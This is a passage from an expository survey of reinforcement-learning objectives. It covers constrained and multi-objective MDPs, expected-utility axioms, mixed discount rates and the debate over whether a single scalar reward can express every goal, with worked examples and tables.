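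If the agent never randomizes, there are only finitely many stationary policies, so nonzero differences in safety between them can't become arbitrarily small. A large enough weight on safety then reproduces strict priority exactly. That weight also makes the right policies optimal when the agent may randomize, because some deterministic policy is always optimal in an MDP with finitely many states and actions. An engineer who only wants the best policy can therefore replace strict priority with a large enough weight on safety, but she needs to know the environment because the required weight depends on it.

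### Expected returns and realized returns

All four rules combine the objectives after averaging over runs. A designer may instead care about how each run turns out.

Suppose two robots each deliver four parcels a day to two departments. The first flips a coin every morning and gives all four to one department. The second gives each department two. Both have expected returns of (2, 2), so the worst-objective rule scores both at 2. If the designer instead takes the smaller of the two departments' counts each day and then averages over days, the first robot scores 0 and the second still scores 2. A department that needs parcels every day will prefer the second robot.

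Subramani and colleagues call the two approaches "outer" and "inner", depending on whether the combining function $f$ is outside or inside the expectation:

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[G_1], \ldots, \mathbb{E}[G_k]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_1, \ldots, G_k)\big]$$

where $G_i$ is the return of one run under reward $i$. The inner version is an ordinary utility over histories, so it satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If the state includes a running total for each objective, a Markov reward can express its full ranking, as with the square root of a single total.

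The outer version generally violates independence. The worst-objective rule ranks a certain return of (1, 1) above a certain return of (4, 0). Mixing each equally with a certain return of (0, 4) gives expected returns of (0.5, 2.5) and (2, 2), which reverses the order. Adding a record of the past can't fix this, because no expected value can produce this ranking of lotteries.

Skalse and Abate's informal explanation of their theorem fits the inner version better. They suggest that the best choice under the worst-objective rule may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. That is true if each run matters separately. Szepesvári proves in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that an agent doesn't need memory if only expected returns matter. For any policy that uses the past, there is a stationary policy with the same visit weights. The stationary policy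 may have to randomize, taking each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the original policy's discounted visits to that state.

### Four histories and a constraint

Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms a constraint violates. An agent chooses L or R twice, and the four possible histories have these totals:

| History | Total $r_1$ | Total $r_2$ |
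|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The designer wants to maximize expected $r_1$ while keeping expected $r_2$ at or above 0. For example, $r_1$ could be speed and $r_2$ a safety margin. She prefers any lottery that meets the constraint to any that doesn't.

She first compares LL for certain with an even chance of RL or RR. LL breaks the constraint, while the coin toss has an expected $r_2$ of exactly 0, so she prefers the coin toss. Now mix each option equally with RR:

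| Lottery | Expected $r_1$ | Expected $r_2$ | Meets the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL or RR, even chance | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| LL | 1 | −1 | No |
| First lottery mixed with RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| LL mixed with RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one with LL has the higher expected $r_1$, so the designer's preference reverses, which violates independence. LL alone would be unacceptable, but RR's safety margin in half the runs lets her use LL in the other half. If she learned that the run would be one of the LL runs, she would want to switch.

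The paper's second example is meant to show a violation of continuity, but it wrongly treats RR as breaking the constraint, when the table gives RR an $r_2$ of 1. Replacing RR with LL as the worst option fixes the example. The best option is then an even chance of RL or RR, with expected totals of 0.5 and 0. The middle option is an even chance of LR or RR, for which both expected totals are 0.

Continuity requires some probability $p$ at which the designer is indifferent between the middle option and a gamble that gives the best option with probability $p$ and LL otherwise. The gamble's expected $r_2$ is $-(1-p)$, so it breaks the constraint for every $p$ below 1, and she prefers the middle option. At $p = 1$ the gamble is the best option, which she strictly prefers to the middle one, so no value of $p$ makes her indifferent.

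### Why a constrained agent may have to randomize

One example in Szepesvári's March 2020 post is a government that must limit the spread of a virus while maintaining economic productivity. He considers two readings of Sutton's hypothesis, as advice to focus on single-objective problems because that is the fastest way to make progress, or as the claim that one reward is enough for any problem. Constrained problems challenge the second reading, unless someone can turn them into ordinary reward problems.

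The obvious way is to add the rewards together, with a multiplier $\lambda$ on the constrained one, and Szepesvári shows why this fails. An agent starts in a left or a right state. On the left, it can stay or move right, and on the right it can only stay. The discount is 0, so only the first step counts:

| Step | Main reward | Constrained reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
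| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 | $1 - \lambda$ |
| Stay on the right | 1 | 1 | $1 + \lambda$ |

The expected constrained reward must be at least 0. Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. If it always moves right, its expected constrained reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which is too low. If it never moves, it meets the constraint, but its expected main reward is only 0.2. The best stationary policy is to move right a quarter of the time, which gives an expected main reward of 0.4 and an expected constrained reward of 0.

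No value of $\lambda$ makes this policy the only optimal one. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent always moves right, and if it is above 1, the agent always stays. At exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including the one that breaks the constraint. More generally, if a randomized policy is optimal under a reward, taking any one of the actions it randomizes over is also optimal. A constrained goal can therefore fail even the weak requirement that the desired policy be uniquely optimal.

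The best policy also depends on where runs start. If the agent starts on the left 60% of the time, it should move right two-thirds of the time. In an ordinary MDP, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

Algorithms can still solve such problems by changing the multiplier while the agent learns. The multiplier rises when the agent violates the constraint and falls when the agent meets it with room to spare. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a broader class of goals, which are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state-action pair and include constrained problems and imitation learning. They show that a stationary reward cannot express all of these goals, and they recast them as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the cost. The reward in their title thus changes as the policy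 improves, whereas a reward in Sutton's sense is usually a fixed definition of the task.

Some engineers won't accept randomization. Szepesvári points out that randomly choosing what customers see on a website is hard to justify to them, and that randomization makes a self-driving car's behavior harder to explain. But if the agent must be deterministic, even checking whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard. He proves this using the problem of finding a tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the first city, with a discount of ½. With $N$ cities, a full tour returns to the first city every $N$ steps and so earns a return of $1/(1 - 2^{-N})$. Two constraints can require exactly this return, and only a full tour achieves it.

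If randomization is allowed and all the rewards share one discount, a linear program can find the best policy. Different discounts make the problem harder. Szepesvári cites Eugene Feinberg's 2000 result that checking feasibility is NP-hard when a problem with $m$ states has $2m - 1$ constraints, each with its own discount.

### Objectives with different discounts

Unequal discounts cause trouble even when there are no constraints and the designer just adds the objectives together. Suppose an agent discounts one good by 0.9 per step and another by 0.5. It can have 1 unit of the first or 1.5 units of the second:

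| When the agent receives the good | 1 unit of the first | 1.5 units of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.5 |
| One step later | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The second good is worth more now, but the first is worth more one step later. This violates memorylessness, because putting the same step before both options reverses the preference. A single multiplier for that step can't account for this reversal, since it would have to be 0.9 for one good and 0.5 for the other.

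Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that this problem is general. He requires each objective and the combined preference to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency, so that the agent still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. He also requires the combined preference to be indifferent whenever every objective is. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, up to a constant. After one step, the parts of the two sides that depend on future behavior must match:

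$$w_1\gamma_1 V_1 + w_2\gamma_2 V_2 = \gamma\,(w_1V_1 + w_2V_2) + \text{constant}$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the separate discounts and $\gamma$ is the combined one. If $V_1$ can change while $V_2$ stays the same, then $\gamma = \gamma_1$. If $V_2$ can also change on its own, then $\gamma = \gamma_2$. The two discounts must therefore be equal, and if they aren't, no Markov reward can combine the objectives.

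Pitis illustrates what happens to an agent that ignores this. At every step it either plays, for a reward of 0.5 discounted by 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 discounted by 0.9. The plans have these values on the first day:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

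He fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. After every step, he multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount and divides it by the combined discount. With a combined discount of 0.9, the first good in the earlier example keeps a weight of 1, while the second drops to 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. One step later, 1.5 units of the second good are worth about 0.83, so the agent takes the first good, as planned.

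Recording the last $H$ steps could require a number of states that grows exponentially with $H$. Pitis adds only one number per objective to the state, the factor by which that objective's weight has changed. If all the discounts are constant, these factors depend only on elapsed time, so adding a clock is enough. The combined goal satisfies the usual four axioms, so this addition recovers its full ranking, but no addition to the state can recover the full ranking for a constraint on expected returns.

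Pitis leaves the combined discount undetermined. It could be, for example, the highest of the separate discounts or whatever value keeps the weights summing to 1. He considers the choice a normative question and warns against settling it by what happens to work.

The repair also gives the agent's initial preferences a strong influence over its later choices. After ten steps, the weight of the second good is about 0.003. If the objectives belong to two people, the impatient one soon has almost no say, even if she is just as impatient as before about what happens next. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the influence of the old weights gradually fades. In one version of the work example, the agent's taste shifts over ten steps toward occasional play. An agent that keeps 90% of the accumulated weights at each step plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. Judged by the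 first day's preferences, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for never changing the plan. The compromise gives up strict consistency and a little of this value so that later preferences can influence what the agent does.

### The dispute over scalar reward

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to the claim by Silver and his co-authors that reward is enough for intelligence. Silver's group had argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that multi-objective methods solve only special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a reward vector with one entry. That is correct, but it doesn't show that any goal needs more than one entry.

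Their better argument is that some desirable trade-offs are not optimal under any weighting of the objectives. Suppose three policies have returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None is worse than another on both objectives, and a designer might want the balanced one. But if the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always scores 4, while at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more.

How much this matters depends on whether she cares about expected or realized returns. If she cares about expected returns, she has no reason to want the balanced policy's (4, 4), because a coin toss between the two extreme policies gives (5, 5). If she cares about each run, the coin toss doesn't help, because every run is still lopsided. Her goal is then a utility over histories, and a single reward can express it once the state includes the running totals. The example therefore rules out weighted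 sums of the original rewards, but not scalar reward in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that no single number can represent the strict priority of one objective over another. The usual reply is that any final choice implies a trade-off. A taxi company that put safety strictly first would cancel every trip, because every trip carries some risk. If it runs taxis, it accepts some risk in exchange for something else, and its choices reveal the rate of exchange.

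This reply is convincing about taxis, but choices can reveal a ranking without revealing a finite exchange rate. An agent with strict priorities, for example, can choose in every situation, and its choices are complete and transitive. Deriving an exchange rate from a ranking also requires continuity, and deriving a weighted sum further requires independence and Harsanyi's condition about indifference. Bowling and colleagues state the reply more carefully when they say that vector rewards can express more only by giving up at least one axiom. That extra expressive power is useful to a designer who rejects continuity, but not to one who accepts all the axioms.

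An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once if the designer changes how much each one matters, whereas an agent that has only seen the combined reward has to learn again. This is one good reason to give an agent a separate reward for each objective, but it is compatible with Sutton's hypothesis, because the agent could still maximize a weighted sum of those rewards at any given time.

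Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that one signal couldn't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. Pitis's theorem supports this if the signal has to be Markov and the two drives have different discounts. But his repair weakens the argument, since an animal would need to track only one more number per drive.

As Bowling and colleagues recount, Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to vector-valued utilities, which rank lotteries by one dimension at a time, in order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies his approach to MDPs.

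Shuwa Miura studied vector rewards for tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies. In his definition, a vector reward expresses such a task if every acceptable policy reaches a minimum return in each dimension and every unacceptable policy falls short in at least one. He proved that vector rewards can express strictly more of these tasks than scalar rewards.

Alice wants the cleaning robot to vacuum one room and mop the other. No Markov reward on the two rooms can express this, but two constraints can. If we ignore discounting, one requires the robot to vacuum at least once per round on average, and the other likewise requires it to mop at least once. Vacuuming both rooms violates the second constraint, mopping both violates the first, and the two acceptable policies satisfy both.

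Miura also showed that vector rewards have limits. A robot that flips a coin in each room to choose between vacuuming and mopping averages one of each per round, so it satisfies both of Alice's constraints even though it often treats the rooms the same way. Other constraints wouldn't help. The robot's visit weights are the average of the two acceptable policies' weights, so it meets any minimum that both policies meet.

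### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating an objective, which they call formalisms. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy order that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only environments with finitely many states and actions, and stationary policies, which may randomize.

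Several formalisms are equally expressive. For example, the inner approach can express exactly what an arbitrary utility over histories can, whether it uses many rewards or only one. One reward is enough because the designer can choose the reward and discount so that every history has a different return. The return then identifies the history, so the combining function can assign each history any utility. This is more a mathematical trick than a practical method, since the function may have to assign very different utilities to nearly equal returns.

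Seven kinds of objective give the main outline of the comparison:

| Objective | A goal it can express | Strictly more expressive than |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Reach the charger soon | – |
| Reward machine | Bring coffee only if someone has ordered it | Markov reward |
| Any utility over histories | Visit A infinitely often | Reward machine |
| Any function of several expected returns | Make some history at least 50% likely, with no credit for more | Any utility over histories |
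| Any ranking of lists of expected returns | Strict priority | Any function of several expected returns |
| Any function that gives each policy a number | Behave well in states the agent never visits | Any function of several expected returns |
| Any ranking of policies | Every goal in the table | Everything else |

The rows for rankings of expected returns and for numbers on policies are incomparable, because each method can express preferences that the other can't. A ranking of expected returns can express some strict priorities that no assignment of real numbers to policies can represent. But it can't distinguish between policies that differ only in unvisited states, which numbers on policies can do.

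Incomparability is also common among the formalisms that engineers are more likely to use. Subramani and colleagues add two more to the incomparable trio of temporal logic, average reward and reward machines: a function of a single expected return, and rewards with an added term for how the agent randomizes. Each of the five can express an order that the other four can't. For example, temporal logic can't rank three deterministic policies as best, middle and worst in an environment without chance, because its formulas can only be true or false. Average reward can't reflect events that happen only at the beginning of an infinite run, because they don't change the average.

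The more expressive formalisms are harder to use. To match an arbitrary function of visit weights, the designer may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 27 rewards for the corridor and 1,200 for a task with 20 states and three actions. She also has to choose a function that combines them. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimize the most expressive formalisms efficiently in general, though they didn't study these difficulties in detail.

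Particular goals can take much less computation to optimize. Researchers already have algorithms for strict priority and for constraints. Skalse and Abate also sketch a general method for any smooth function of the expected returns. The algorithm estimates each $J_i$, calculates how small changes to the policy would affect the function, and adjusts the policy to increase the function's value. The worst-objective rule isn't smooth where two objectives tie, but they describe a smooth version.
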